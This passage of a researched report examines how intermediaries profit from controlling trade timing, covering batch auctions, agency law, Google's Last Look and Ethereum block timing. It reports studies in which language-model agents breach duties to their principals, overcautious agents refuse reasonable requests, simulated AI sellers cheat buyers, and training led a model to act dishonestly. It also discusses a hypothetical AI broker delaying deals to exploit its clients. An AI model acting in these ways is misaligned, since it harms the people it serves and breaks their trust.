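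A slow dealer, such as one that relies on a language model, would need a delay of several seconds, which would bring back a valuable last look. A batch auction protects a slow dealer without giving it a last look, because the dealer can't cancel after the auction closes.

Aquilina and colleagues list several speed bump proposals that regulators have had to decide on, from IEX, the Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe's EDGA exchange, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange. They found no broad agreement among regulators on what, if anything, to do about the races.

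### Loyal agents in a bad game

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, apply this reasoning to AI. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The three computer scientists argue that in a market it also depends on the rules for entering, ranking and matching orders. If those rules reward racing or strategic delay, an agent that learns from experience may learn to race or delay, and aligning each agent separately may not prevent this.

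The example of the five firms shows why. Suppose each firm has an AI agent that is perfectly loyal to its owner. Each agent will snipe, because its owner loses money otherwise. If one owner tells its agent never to take a stale quote, that firm gives up $16 an hour, the remaining firms win its races, and the half-spread stays at 2 cents, so investors save nothing. All five agents are doing what their owners want, and the harm falls on investors, whom none of the agents represents.

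An agent designed to consider more than its owner's interests could refuse to snipe even when its owner wanted it to. But this would help investors only if nearly every agent refused, because a single firm with an ordinary trading program could take all the profits from sniping. Changing the exchange's rules affects every trader, including those whose software nobody has tried to align.

Inverso and colleagues want exchanges to write their rules in a precise mathematical form that a computer can analyze. In their model, orders behave like chemicals. Compatible orders react to produce trades, better-priced orders block worse ones, and whatever doesn't react stays for the next step. With such a model, an exchange could prove that its system always respects priority, or that it never fails to match two orders that should trade.

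Testing whether an exchange's system provably follows its published rules would catch some abuses. If an exchange secretly let favoured dealers jump the queue, as the plaintiffs allege Currenex did, its system would fail the test. But an exchange with continuous trading can pass the same kind of test and still reward sniping, because sniping comes from how traders respond to the rules. Inverso and colleagues recognise this, and separate what a designer can build into a market from what emerges only when agents use it.

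Their position paper includes no experiment showing that AI agents learn to race or delay. The London races show that firms respond to these incentives, so agents built to make money for firms probably would too. It is less clear what a general-purpose agent would do if its owner only asked it to buy some euros.

### Two agents and no order book

Most deals in which an AI agent might act as an intermediary don't happen on an exchange. Aldridge describes markets of AI agents as bilateral by default, meaning that one agent bargains directly with another. The case against continuous trading applies to only some of these deals.

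This view carries over well when one offer is open to several people. Suppose an agent offers 200 gearboxes at a fixed price, and the price of steel jumps. Several buyers' agents notice, and the first to accept gets the bargain. This is the same race as in London, but over seconds instead of microseconds. The seller can use the same remedy by collecting bids until noon and selling to the highest bidder. The buyers will then bid the price up to what the gearboxes are worth.

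Buyers already do something similar with a request for quote, in which they ask several dealers for a price and take the best one. Aldridge calls this a sealed-bid auction that one trader starts. It makes dealers compete on price at a time the customer chooses, but the customer also decides when the auction ends and whether to buy at all, like the purchasing agent that kept three suppliers waiting until Friday.

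With only two traders, there may be no race for a batch auction to stop. The importer in Ohio would pay up to $1,000,100 for the exporter's euros, and the exporter would accept $1,000,000. Suppose a batch auction at five past eight took both limits and set the price halfway between them, at $1,000,050. The broker could no longer wait until three o'clock to exploit their impatience. But each company would have a reason to misstate its limit. If the importer says $1,000,040 to bring the price down and the exporter says $1,000,060 to push it up, they don't trade, and both miss a deal that would have suited them.

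No auction design would fully solve this problem. In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private and can't be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The problem is small in a busy market, because one trader's limit rarely sets the price. Batch auctions work well on stock exchanges partly because so many people take part.

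Patience is another timing advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's place in a queue. In Rubinstein's 1982 model, the standard model of bargaining by alternating offers, the more patient side gets the larger share. An AI agent that loses little by waiting has this advantage even if every message arrives instantly and every offer is binding. Holding the auction at a fixed time doesn't remove it, since the patient side can skip today's auction and come back tomorrow.

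The table applies these points to the ways an AI broker could profit from the importer and the exporter.

| How the broker gains | Would a batch auction prevent it? |
|---|---|
| It takes an offer that news has made too cheap | Yes, if at least two buyers compete |
| It refuses a trade after the price has moved | Yes, if the result binds everyone |
| It holds the exporter's offer back while it looks for other buyers | Only if the exporter can enter its offer directly |
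| It waits until both companies are desperate | Only if someone else sets the time |
| It tells one company the news before the other | No |

In most rows, the answer depends on who runs the auction. A stock exchange's auction follows a published schedule, and the exchange doesn't normally trade in it. A broker that collects the offers, sees them first and decides when to close the auction keeps most of its advantage. Similarly, some blockchains clear trades in batches but let whoever assembles a batch profit from how they arrange it.

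An exchange can also impose its rules on everyone who trades there, whereas two companies bargaining through a broker are bound only by terms they have accepted. The broker usually writes those terms and has no reason to offer ones that cost it money. A marketplace that hosted many agents could require timed auctions, but if it earned a fee on every trade, it would have the same reason as a stock exchange to prefer rules that increase trading.

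## The view that the agent's loyalty is what matters

The AI broker in the earlier example could hold back the exporter's offer, pass on a price cut late, or wait until both companies were desperate. These tactics hurt a client only because the broker puts its own profit first. A broker that wanted the best result for the importer could use the same control over timing to find cheaper euros, and the importer would have no reason to take it away.

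Delay can also help the client. A fund that needs $500 million in euros would push the price up by buying them all at once, so it wants a broker that can spread the purchases out and pause when the market is thin. A rule that fixed the moment of every trade would make that harder. People who hold this view would let the agent choose the timing but give it a duty to do so in its client's interest. They would also want an AI agent to be trained to follow that duty.

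### What agents owe their clients

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarises US agency law, and courts often follow it. Under its rules, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with their relationship. The agent must not take a material benefit from a third party through its position, deal with the principal as an opposing party, or use the principal's confidential information for its own ends.

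If the AI broker was the importer's agent, these duties together forbid most of what it did, even though none of them mentions time. A broker that buys the exporter's euros and resells them to the importer is an opposing party. If it waits until three o'clock because the importer has revealed an afternoon deadline, it is using confidential information for its own benefit. A market maker owes none of these duties because it never agreed to act for the client.

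A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach these duties. The agent must first disclose every fact it knows, or should know, that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, and the consent must cover a specific transaction or a type of transaction that the principal could expect. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025), UK law lets the principal and agent agree to depart from the agent's duties, but the duties are a strong default. In the US, a clause allowing an AI broker to delay any order at its discretion would probably not count as informed consent, though a clause allowing it to hold the exporter's offer for up to an hour and keep half of any gain might qualify.

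An agent that serves both sides must tell each that it also acts for the other, deal fairly with both, and disclose to each the facts that would affect that side's judgment. When the exporter cuts its price at 8:10, a broker acting for both companies would have to tell the importer before the importer agrees to pay more. But the exporter's lowest acceptable price would also affect the importer's judgment, and the exporter told the broker that price in confidence. The Restatement addresses this conflict by allowing a principal to say that it does not wish to know certain facts. A mediator could ask both companies at the start to agree that it will keep their limits private and immediately pass on every offer and every change to an offer.

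That agreement would stop the mediator from delaying news, but not from waiting until three o'clock to propose a deal. Waiting involves no lies or hidden offers, so only the general duty to deal fairly applies, and a court would have to decide how much waiting is fair.

### How long a stockbroker may wait

Stockbrokers in the US owe their customers a more specific duty, called best execution. FINRA, the industry body that regulates them, requires them to use reasonable diligence to get a price as favourable as market conditions allow. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) explains that the duty comes partly from an agent's duty of loyalty, but that brokers also owe it when they act as dealers, trading with the customer on their own account.

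FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to make every effort to execute a customer's order "fully and promptly" if the order can trade at the current market price. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 22-04* (2022) reports that brokers completed 97.03% of ordinary market orders in less than a tenth of a second and 99.55% in less than half a second. Yet some firms' supervision systems flagged an order only if it took more than 30 seconds, and FINRA told firms to review such thresholds. In the earlier currency example, a wait that long was worth more than an honest trade.

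Those figures are for "held" orders, which the broker must try to execute immediately. A customer can instead place a "not held" order, which gives the broker discretion over time and price. Large investors often do this so that the broker can fill the order gradually. FINRA then relieves the broker of its usual responsibility for timing, as long as it exercises its judgment properly and seeks the best result. This is close to what the loyalty view recommends, and it seems to suit customers who understand the bargain.

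This arrangement works less well for customers who don't know they have agreed to it. FINRA has seen firms put blanket clauses in account agreements that treat all of a customer's orders as not held, including those of small investors who expect an immediate trade. Other firms accept held orders and pass them on to another firm as not held. FINRA is considering guidance on both practices. The provider of an AI agent could similarly give itself the right to decide when to trade by adding one sentence to its terms of service.

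US rules may soon rely more on the broker's duty of best execution. In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed dropping Rule 611. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* describes the rule as stopping exchanges from trading at worse prices than the best displayed elsewhere. The SEC argued that markets are now fast and competitive, and that best execution would still protect customers. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, reports that a senior official expects the change in the first quarter of 2027. FINRA asked for comments by 25 September on how its own guidance should adapt, including how brokers should weigh an exchange's delays and speed bumps when deciding whether to connect to it, and whether using AI to handle orders needs separate guidance.

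The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, requires firms to take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result for clients, taking speed into account among other factors. Firms must also execute orders promptly and fairly in relation to other clients' orders and their own trading. EU law is stricter than US law about the conflict of interest that arises when brokers are paid to send retail clients' orders to a particular venue. A 2024 amendment bans these payments, and the last national exemptions were due to end on 30 June 2026. In the US, FINRA permits them if they do not interfere with best execution.

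Neither set of rules covers the importer's purchase of euros for immediate delivery or a manufacturer's purchase of gearboxes. Clients of AI brokers in those markets would have to rely on general agency law, their contracts and voluntary codes.

### When software makes the deal

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A company whose AI agent buys euros therefore can't usually get out of the purchase by arguing that nobody approved it. The EU leaves most such questions to national contract law.

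The same US act treats a message as received once it reaches the recipient's system, whether or not anyone has looked at it. The withdrawal of an offer generally takes effect when the other side receives it. Suppose the exporter withdraws its offer while the importer's agent is still reasoning, and the agent accepts 20 seconds later. The acceptance is probably too late, even if the agent had not yet read the withdrawal.

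In 2017 a fault at the crypto exchange Quoine let the trading firm B2C2's software sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine, the intermediary, cancelled the trades the next day. Singapore's Court of Appeal held in 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract, because its terms made completed trades irreversible. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority asked what the firm's programmer knew when writing the software. That test would be harder to apply to a language model, whose developer may never have considered the kind of trade in question.

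An AI agent can't owe anyone a duty of loyalty, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons and a model isn't a legal person. Responsibility for its delays falls on whoever operates it. A brokerage that runs the AI broker answers for it, and FINRA has told firms that its rules apply to AI as to any other technology. If the importer runs its own agent, the importer bears the loss from a delay unless the software's supplier promised something about timing, and standard software terms usually limit such claims. Responsibility is least clear for the "bowling-shoe" agents that platforms lend to visitors. Whether the platform has agreed to act for the user may depend on what it told the user.

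Slowness creates another risk for the principal. Suppose the importer lowers its limit at 8:30, and its agent accepts the exporter's offer at the old limit a few seconds later. Under the Restatement, a principal who withdraws an agent's authority is still bound by the agent's deal with an outsider who reasonably believes the agent has that authority. If courts treat software the same way, the exporter could hold the importer to the deal.

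### Training an agent to be loyal

Several studies from 2026 test whether language models keep duties like these. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) turned five duties from agency law into automatic checks. Seventeen open-weight models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated principal. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality.

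Two of Liu's results concern time. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened its limit partway through. Of the agreements agents reached after such a change, 13% satisfied only the old limit, which is the error in the 8:30 example. In another set of tests, the other side falsely claimed that its offer was about to expire. This made almost no difference to how often agents served their principal faithfully. Liu did not test whether agents would invent such deadlines themselves.

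In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train loyalty into small models. Their 10,298 examples covered attempts by the other party to learn the principal's secrets and attempts to sway the agent's decision by planting misleading material, such as a fake endorsement.

For the first problem, a second language model reads the agent's reply and tries to work out the principal's private facts. Each fact i has a weight w from 1 to 3 for how damaging it would be, and a score s from 0 to 1 for how much of it the reply gives away. Leakage is the weighted average

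L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and the agent's reward is U − 0.5L, where U, also between 0 and 1, measures progress on the task. Suppose the importer's limit has a weight of 3 and its deadline a weight of 2. If the agent says that it needs the euros today, it gives away the whole deadline and perhaps a third of the limit, so L is 0.6. With a U of 0.67, the agent earns 0.37. A reply that made the same progress and revealed nothing would earn 0.67.

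The table shows results on examples that the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Task progress before | Task progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19% | – | 65% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11% | – | 66% | – |

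A check of the trained models' replies found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, about as often as before training, so the models had not simply learned to lie. Most of the improvement carried over to an opponent they had not trained against. The second problem was harder. After training, Llama-3.1-8B made the right decision in 71% of the manipulated cases, up from 59%, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 88% without this training. Extra training in mathematics did not make a model more loyal.

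In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models, several of them now a generation or more old. Each model acted for a principal in conversations with another party who probed, flattered and applied pressure. The main comparison used 36 situations under three sets of instructions, and two other models judged whether the agent had harmed its principal. Nine models harmed their principal in less than 20% of cases. Three did in 54% to 75%, mostly because they had become too suspicious to help anyone. These three refused the principal's reasonable requests in 67% of conversations and leaked a secret in only 3%.

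Li and Shi then tried a prompt with seven loyalty rules, and separately trained small models to imitate a more loyal one. With both methods, fewer leaks tended to mean more refusals, and vice versa, and Li and Shi concluded that this trade-off may be structural. Huang and colleagues' training cut one small model's refusals from 42% to 11% on Li and Shi's test while its leaks fell from 12% to 10%, which casts some doubt on that conclusion.

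Neither *Loyal Agents* nor *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* tests timing. Both measure whether an agent leaks information or harms its principal in other ways, such as by giving way under pressure, being misled or refusing a fair request. In their tests, no price moves while the agent decides and the agent gains nothing by waiting, so a model could score perfectly on both and still hold back the exporter's offer for an hour. Their results matter for timing mainly because an agent that leaks its principal's deadline tells the other side how long to wait.

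Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, test a situation closer to the broker's temptation. In their simulated markets, GPT-5.1 played sellers who knew what each buyer needed when the buyer did not, as a car mechanic often does. Sellers given no goal, or told to pursue their own profit, cheated when they could. In single encounters, telling sellers to care about fairness or everyone's welfare nearly eliminated the cheating. When the markets ran for 16 rounds, letting sellers build a reputation had small and inconsistent effects.

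This supports the idea that an agent's goals matter more than the threat of losing customers. But sellers write their own agents' instructions, and a seller who profits from cheating has little reason to ask for fairness. A rule that forced sellers to fix the buyer's problem also brought every buyer into the market, whatever the sellers' goals, although sellers could still overcharge.

### A mediator that arrives after the deal

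Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a mediator with very little power over timing. In January 2026, they had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one group, any agreement was final. In the other, once a pair had agreed, an AI mediator interviewed each side privately for about three minutes and then proposed a revised deal. The first deal stood unless both sides accepted the revision.

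Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. The mediator did not change the price in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms the pair had not discussed, such as when payment was due and who would handle the transfer. People who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not.

Settling the price first makes it safer to be honest with the mediator. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it during price negotiations, because a seller who knew about it could hold out for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer.

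Bringing in the mediator only after the companies have a deal also removes most of its opportunities to profit from timing, whether or not it is loyal. Suppose the importer and the exporter first settle on $1,000,050 between themselves. The mediator then learns that the exporter has a payroll to meet and suggests that the importer pay a few hours early. If the mediator delays, the companies lose only the improvement. It can't offer the exporter's euros to someone else or wait for either company to become desperate, because each already has a deal.

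Some timing power would remain in a market where prices move. Suppose the mediator proposes exchanging the money in the afternoon instead, at the price already agreed. As the euro moves, the proposal becomes better for one company and worse for the other, so whichever answers second has a small last look. This did not arise in the experiment because the price of a web domain doesn't change in three minutes.

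The design also doesn't address the first round of bargaining, where patience and deadlines determine the price. The experiment used one low-stakes scenario and mainly measured self-reported satisfaction. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from an interviewer's attention, which the other group did not get. The mediator, GPT-4.1, earned no commission, so the experiment doesn't show how a mediator with a stake in the outcome would behave.

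### Whose interests come first

Khan and Pozen argued in 2019 that a for-profit company can't be loyal to its users when it also owes a duty to its shareholders. They worried that calling such companies fiduciaries, meaning people or firms with a legal duty of loyalty, would mainly help them avoid stricter regulation. Tuch replied in 2021 that fiduciary law often governs people who serve several principals, and that Khan and Pozen had confused the duties of a company with those of its managers. Yang and Nyarko, who summarise the debate, think Khan and Pozen's objection has less force against a mediator that serves two people in one deal and doesn't make money from their information.

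Tuch's reply shows that the law can impose such a duty, as it already does on law firms that also want to make a profit, but imposing the duty doesn't make it profitable to keep. The AI broker could earn $35 by matching the two companies at once, or $700 by waiting until three o'clock. If it had a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $6,650 to make honesty more profitable. The chance may well be lower, because a disloyal broker can claim it was waiting for a better price, as honest brokers sometimes do. The SEC's proposal also gives some support to Khan and Pozen's worry about regulation, because it relies partly on brokers' existing duty to justify removing a rule about prices.

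Even a perfectly loyal agent could cause harm, because it is loyal only to its own principal. Suppose the exporter sends its one-hour offer directly to the importer's agent. By the earlier formula, waiting until the last minute to decide gains the importer about $814 on average. The agent tells no lies and breaks no duty by waiting, and it could even fail the importer by accepting at once. The purchasing agent that kept three suppliers waiting until Friday may also have been perfectly loyal.

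The exporter would be safer with a loyal agent of its own to set the terms of the offer. If both sides have equally capable agents, each can guard against the other's delays. A small supplier without an agent would still be exposed to those delays.

An agent could also consider the other side's interests, but it may be difficult to train an agent to do this and still bargain hard. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's finding that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Anthropic dropped this training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

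## Software intermediaries that already decide last

Nobody knows yet whether AI brokers will use their control over timing against the people they deal with, but simpler software has had such control for years. In online advertising, Google's exchange had access to the best competing bid before it settled its own price. On the Ethereum blockchain, whoever assembles a batch of transactions chooses their order, and whoever publishes the batch can wait for a better moment. A lawsuit made the advertising case public, and Ethereum keeps a public record of its transactions.

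### Google's last look

When someone opens a news site, the publisher sells the advertising space while the page loads. A program called an ad server picks the ad. Google supplies the dominant ad server, DFP. Google also owns AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for space, and AdWords, a tool that many advertisers use to bid. Google therefore works for the seller and many of the buyers, and also runs the auction.

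DFP originally gave AdX the first chance to buy each space, a policy known as First Look, and other exchanges competed for what was left. Publishers got around this with header bidding, which collects live bids from several other exchanges before the page contacts DFP. The publisher then entered the best of those bids into DFP, which passed it to AdX as the price to beat. This gave AdX an advantage known as Last Look, because it could run its auction knowing the other exchanges' highest bid, and they had no chance to reply.

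Suppose the best bid from the other exchanges is $4.00 per thousand views. On AdX, one advertiser would pay up to $6.00 and the next would pay $3.50. Because AdX has access to that $4.00 bid, the first advertiser can win at $4.01. The advertiser who bid $4.00 might have paid up to $5.00, but it can't raise its bid.

The publisher gets a cent more than its best other offer, but it could earn more if everyone sent a sealed bid and the winner paid what it bid. The AdX advertiser would then not know about the $4.00. If it bid four fifths of what the space is worth to it, it would bid $4.80, and the publisher would earn 79 cents more.

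Over many auctions, the publisher's loss depends on how much advertisers' valuations vary. Suppose the other exchanges always bid $4.00, and the highest valuation among AdX advertisers is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $8.00. With Last Look, AdX wins half the auctions and the publisher earns about $4.00 per auction. With sealed bids, AdX wins three auctions in eight, at an average of $5.20, and the publisher earns an average of $4.45 across all auctions. If the highest AdX valuation ranges only from $3.00 to $5.00, the publisher earns about $4.00 either way, but AdX wins half the auctions with Last Look and none with sealed bids. Last Look can therefore take business from rival exchanges even without reducing the publisher's revenue.

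Rivals also suffer adverse selection, because they win only the ad spaces that every AdX advertiser valued below their bid. Some of those advertisers may know that the reader has just bought the product. A sensible rival would respond by bidding less, which would hurt the publisher too.

Unlike last look in currency trading, none of this needs a price to move, because AdX profited from learning what somebody else had offered.

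### What the court decided

On 17 April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the ad exchange and publisher ad server markets for display ads on the open web. She rejected a further claim about advertiser ad networks. Google held 91% of the ad server market, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*. A later court filing by the Department of Justice (2025) quotes the judge's conclusion that Last Look "entrenched Google's monopoly power", disadvantaged its publisher customers and harmed competition.

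Google relied on the Supreme Court case *Trinko* to argue that the law doesn't generally oblige a company to deal with its rivals. The judge rejected that defence, as Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* explains. Google also says it phased out First Look and Last Look many years ago.

The ruling is strong evidence that a software intermediary used the last move against its own customers. It doesn't make deciding last illegal in general, because the case was about monopoly. A small exchange that did the same thing might not break competition law, though it might break its contract with the publisher or a duty of loyalty.

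In September 2026 Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising business but accepted most of the proposed rules on its conduct. Google had promised not to use First Look or Last Look for open-web display ads, according to AdExchanger's *Google Won’t Have To Break Up Its Ad Tech Business*. The Department of Justice (2026) says the court prohibited Google from repeating its past anticompetitive conduct and ordered AdX to submit live bids to competing ad servers. Google must also connect AdX to Prebid, the open-source software behind most header bidding.

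The order to share live bids may matter more than the ban. If AdX has to submit its bid alongside the other exchanges, the publisher's software can compare all the bids and make the last decision itself. A ban on a named practice is easier to get around. Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) describes evidence that Google introduced a new tactic whenever it phased out one that customers considered unfair. Last Look followed First Look, and Google's Unified Pricing Rules later stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other bidders. Montoya thinks the judge gave this history too little weight.

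The remedies are not yet final. On 2 October 2026 the two sides filed one draft judgment with competing wording on deadlines, data and the powers of a court-appointed monitor. It was still unsigned four days later, according to Rijo's (2026) *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*. The rules would last six years and would not cover ads in mobile apps or on streaming services. Google said in 2025 that it would appeal, according to NewsNation's *Google's digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly*. The Justice Department has left open the possibility of appealing the court's refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

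### Choosing the order of transactions

Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds. For each slot, the network picks a validator, one of the computers that maintain it, to propose the next block of transactions. Most transactions wait in a public queue before they enter a block. Whoever assembles the block can put them in any order, leave some out and add its own. The extra profit from these choices is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

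Suppose a trading pool holds 1,000 ether and $3 million in digital dollars. A formula sets the price instead of a dealer. It keeps the product of the two holdings constant, so each purchase of ether raises the price of the next. A customer spends $30,000 and, ignoring fees, should receive 9.90 ether. But the block builder, who assembles the block of transactions, sees the order and first buys $15,000 worth of ether. The customer's order then goes through at a higher price and brings in only 9.80 ether. Immediately afterwards, the builder sells its ether for $15,299, making $299 at the customer's expense without having to predict the price.

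Aldridge describes maximal extractable value (MEV) as an institutionalised form of the front-running that batch auctions were meant to remove. Ethereum's blocks resemble batches, but their transactions take effect one after another, each at the price the previous one left, so whoever sets the order has power over the prices. Protocols that let users verify the order can limit this power.

Proposers seldom assemble blocks themselves. They auction the job to specialists known as builders. More than 90% of blocks go through a system called MEV-Boost (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025, *The Free Option Problem of ePBS*). A builder sends its block and its bid to a relay, a trusted go-between. The relay shows the proposer only the bid and a short summary that identifies the block, and releases the full contents once the proposer has signed.

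This is a form of commit-reveal, a procedure in which parties lock in hidden choices before any are revealed. It stops the proposer from copying the builder's profitable trades, but it doesn't give the customer the same protection from the builder, who could read the customer's order from the start.

Builders also profit from stale quotes. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, so it goes out of date whenever the price moves on an outside exchange. The first trader in the next block can buy from the pool at the old price and sell outside at the new one. Mazorra and colleagues report that these trades take up about 2% of block space and supply roughly 20% of block value. Most of the leading firms that make them are integrated with a major builder.

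### Waiting for a higher bid

Under Ethereum's rules, a proposer should publish its block at the start of its slot. Other validators vote on the block, and they normally wait up to four seconds into the slot for it to arrive. A proposer can use part of that time to let builders raise their bids as new transactions come in and outside prices move. It has to publish early enough for the block to reach most of the voters.

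Suppose the best bid is $150 at the start of the slot and $170 two seconds later, and the proposer also earns a fixed reward of $100 if the network accepts its block. By waiting, the proposer risks $270 to gain $20, so waiting is profitable on average if it adds less than about 7.4 percentage points to the chance of missing the slot.

Much of that $20 comes from the next proposer, who would otherwise have collected the value that arrived in those two seconds. If every proposer starts waiting two seconds, each block again covers 12 seconds of activity and nobody earns more than before, apart from a one-time gain when the waiting begins. But every block is more likely to arrive late. As with the faster cables in the stock market, each participant has a reason to join a race that leaves the group worse off.

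In 2023 proposers were mostly not using this power on purpose. *Time is Money* (2023) found that delaying blocks was profitable, but that proposers were not doing it to collect more MEV. They had reason to start, because the fixed rewards for proposing had fallen sharply when Ethereum changed how it selects proposers, which left validators more dependent on fees and MEV (*Time Moves Faster When There is Nothing You Anticipate*, 2023).

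By the summer of 2024, at least one large operator was delaying its blocks. *Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) examines when blocks first reached the network between mid-July and mid-August of that year and finds very long delays in those from Kiln, a company that runs validators for others. It links such delays to missed blocks and mistaken votes, though the most skilled operators had learned to delay without missing many slots themselves.

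An intermediary may therefore wait some time before adopting a profitable delay. A clean record in the early months of AI brokerage would be weak evidence of how the same firms would behave later.

### Committing to a block and then withholding it

In the current auction, the relay publishes the block as soon as the proposer has signed, so the builder has nothing left to decide. But everyone has to trust the relay. An upgrade called Glamsterdam is meant to remove the relay by writing the auction into Ethereum's rules, a design called enshrined proposer-builder separation, or ePBS. Builders would put up a deposit, and the network would deduct the winning bid from it.

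The same design would give the builder a last look. The proposer commits to the block at the start of the slot. Under the timetable that Mazorra and colleagues studied, the builder then has four seconds to publish the transactions but ten to deliver the accompanying large bundles of data, called blobs. Blobs take about two seconds to spread, so the builder can watch outside prices for roughly eight seconds before deciding whether to send them. If it doesn't send them, the block has no effect and the slot stays empty.

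Under enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS), a builder can still withhold a block after committing to it. The builder owes the proposer its bid either way, so it will publish only if the block is still worth having. Mazorra and colleagues call this a free option because the builder pays no extra penalty for using it. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) describes ePBS as preventing such withholding, but that is right only in the sense that the proposer gets paid whatever happens.

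At the start of its slot, one block from the builder Titan was worth 0.058 ether to Titan and the traders whose orders it contained, treated as one firm. The price of ether then fell. After about 3.5 seconds the block had become a loss, and by the eighth second the loss was 0.064 ether. Under the old system, Titan could not back out. Under ePBS, it could have avoided the loss by withholding the data, but everyone else's transactions would have had to wait for another block.

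The right to refuse a currency trade grew in value roughly in proportion to volatility once the typical move was much larger than the spread. A builder's option can grow faster, because the builder also chooses how much to trade. Suppose a pool holds $100 million worth of ether at the correct price, and the builder's block contains nothing else of value. If ether typically moves by 5 basis points in eight seconds, then under the model of Mazorra and colleagues the builder does best to buy about $31,000 worth, and the option is worth about $2.50. If ether typically moves ten times as much, by 50 basis points, the best purchase rises to about $306,000 and the option's value rises about a hundredfold, to $253.

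The builder in this example knowingly pays more than the market price and publishes the block only when ether rises enough to cover the difference, which happens 27% of the time. Most of the builder's gain comes from the people who supplied the pool's money. Real builders would withhold blocks far less often, since most blocks also contain fees and other profits they would lose.

Expected news would make the option more tempting. Mazorra and colleagues imagine a popular betting market on a US presidential election, with important news due within minutes. A trader working with a builder could buy every available bet on one side, wait almost eight seconds, and publish the block only if favorable news had arrived. Otherwise they could withhold the block and try again when the builder next won a slot.

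### Calm days and volatile days

Mazorra and colleagues estimated how often builders would use the option by examining 1.88 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. For each one, they valued the trades against prices on the exchange Binance over the next eight seconds and checked whether the builder would have done better to withhold the block.

Builders would have left the slot empty for 0.82% of blocks overall. The share was low on most days but reached about 6% on the most volatile ones. The option to leave slots empty was worth a median of 0.84 ether a day to all builders together, and more than 40 ether on some volatile days. Builders would therefore use it mostly when prices were moving fastest, which is also when waiting another 12 seconds can hurt a trader most.

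The share of blocks that would have been profitable to withhold also varied widely by builder. It was 0.66% for Titan and 0.75% for beaverbuild, the two largest builders, but 23% for gigabuilder, a tiny builder that got about 85% of its blocks' value from trades against outside prices. The large builders would still account for most of the empty slots because they make most of the blocks.

These estimates could be too low or too high. Builders couldn't use the option at the time, so they had no reason to make the larger trades that it rewards, and actual use could be higher. But some large trades may have moved the Binance price themselves, which would make the option look more valuable than it was. The estimates also fall if the previous slot was empty, because its unused transactions make the next block more valuable, and withholding would then have been profitable in only 0.3% of blocks.

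The table shows how changes to the rules would affect the overall figure.

| Time to decide | Penalty for withholding, in ether | Blocks worth withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | None | 0.82% |
| 6 seconds | None | Under 0.55% |
| 4 seconds | None | Under 0.41% |
| 2 seconds | None | Under 0.19% |
| 8 seconds | 0.075 | About 0.2% |
| 8 seconds | 0.5 | About 0.11% |
| 8 seconds | Rises after each withheld block and falls otherwise; 0.104 on average | About 0.10% |

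The adjustable penalty works about as well as a fixed one nearly five times as large, and the network can set it without market price data. But any penalty also falls on builders who miss the deadline by accident and raises the amount of money a new builder needs. Shortening the window would defeat part of the upgrade's purpose, because the long deadlines are meant to let Ethereum handle more transactions and data.

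In September 2025, Mazorra and colleagues described Glamsterdam as upcoming. In January 2026, *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* still described relays as the system in use. The figures for the free option are therefore forecasts based on past blocks, whereas the proposers' delays have already happened.

### From fixed rules to conversations

None of these intermediaries needed artificial intelligence. AdX only had to beat a price it already had, a proposer needs little more than a timer, and a builder can compare the outside price with a threshold. An AI broker that is bad at strategy could still exploit its clients if its operator connected it to a few lines of ordinary code.

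Volatility and waiting time raise the builder's gains, much as they do for a currency dealer. Waiting helps proposers for a similar reason, and also because they collect the fees from transactions that arrive in the meantime. In advertising, which has no real equivalent of volatility, the variation in what advertisers would pay determines how much the last move is worth.

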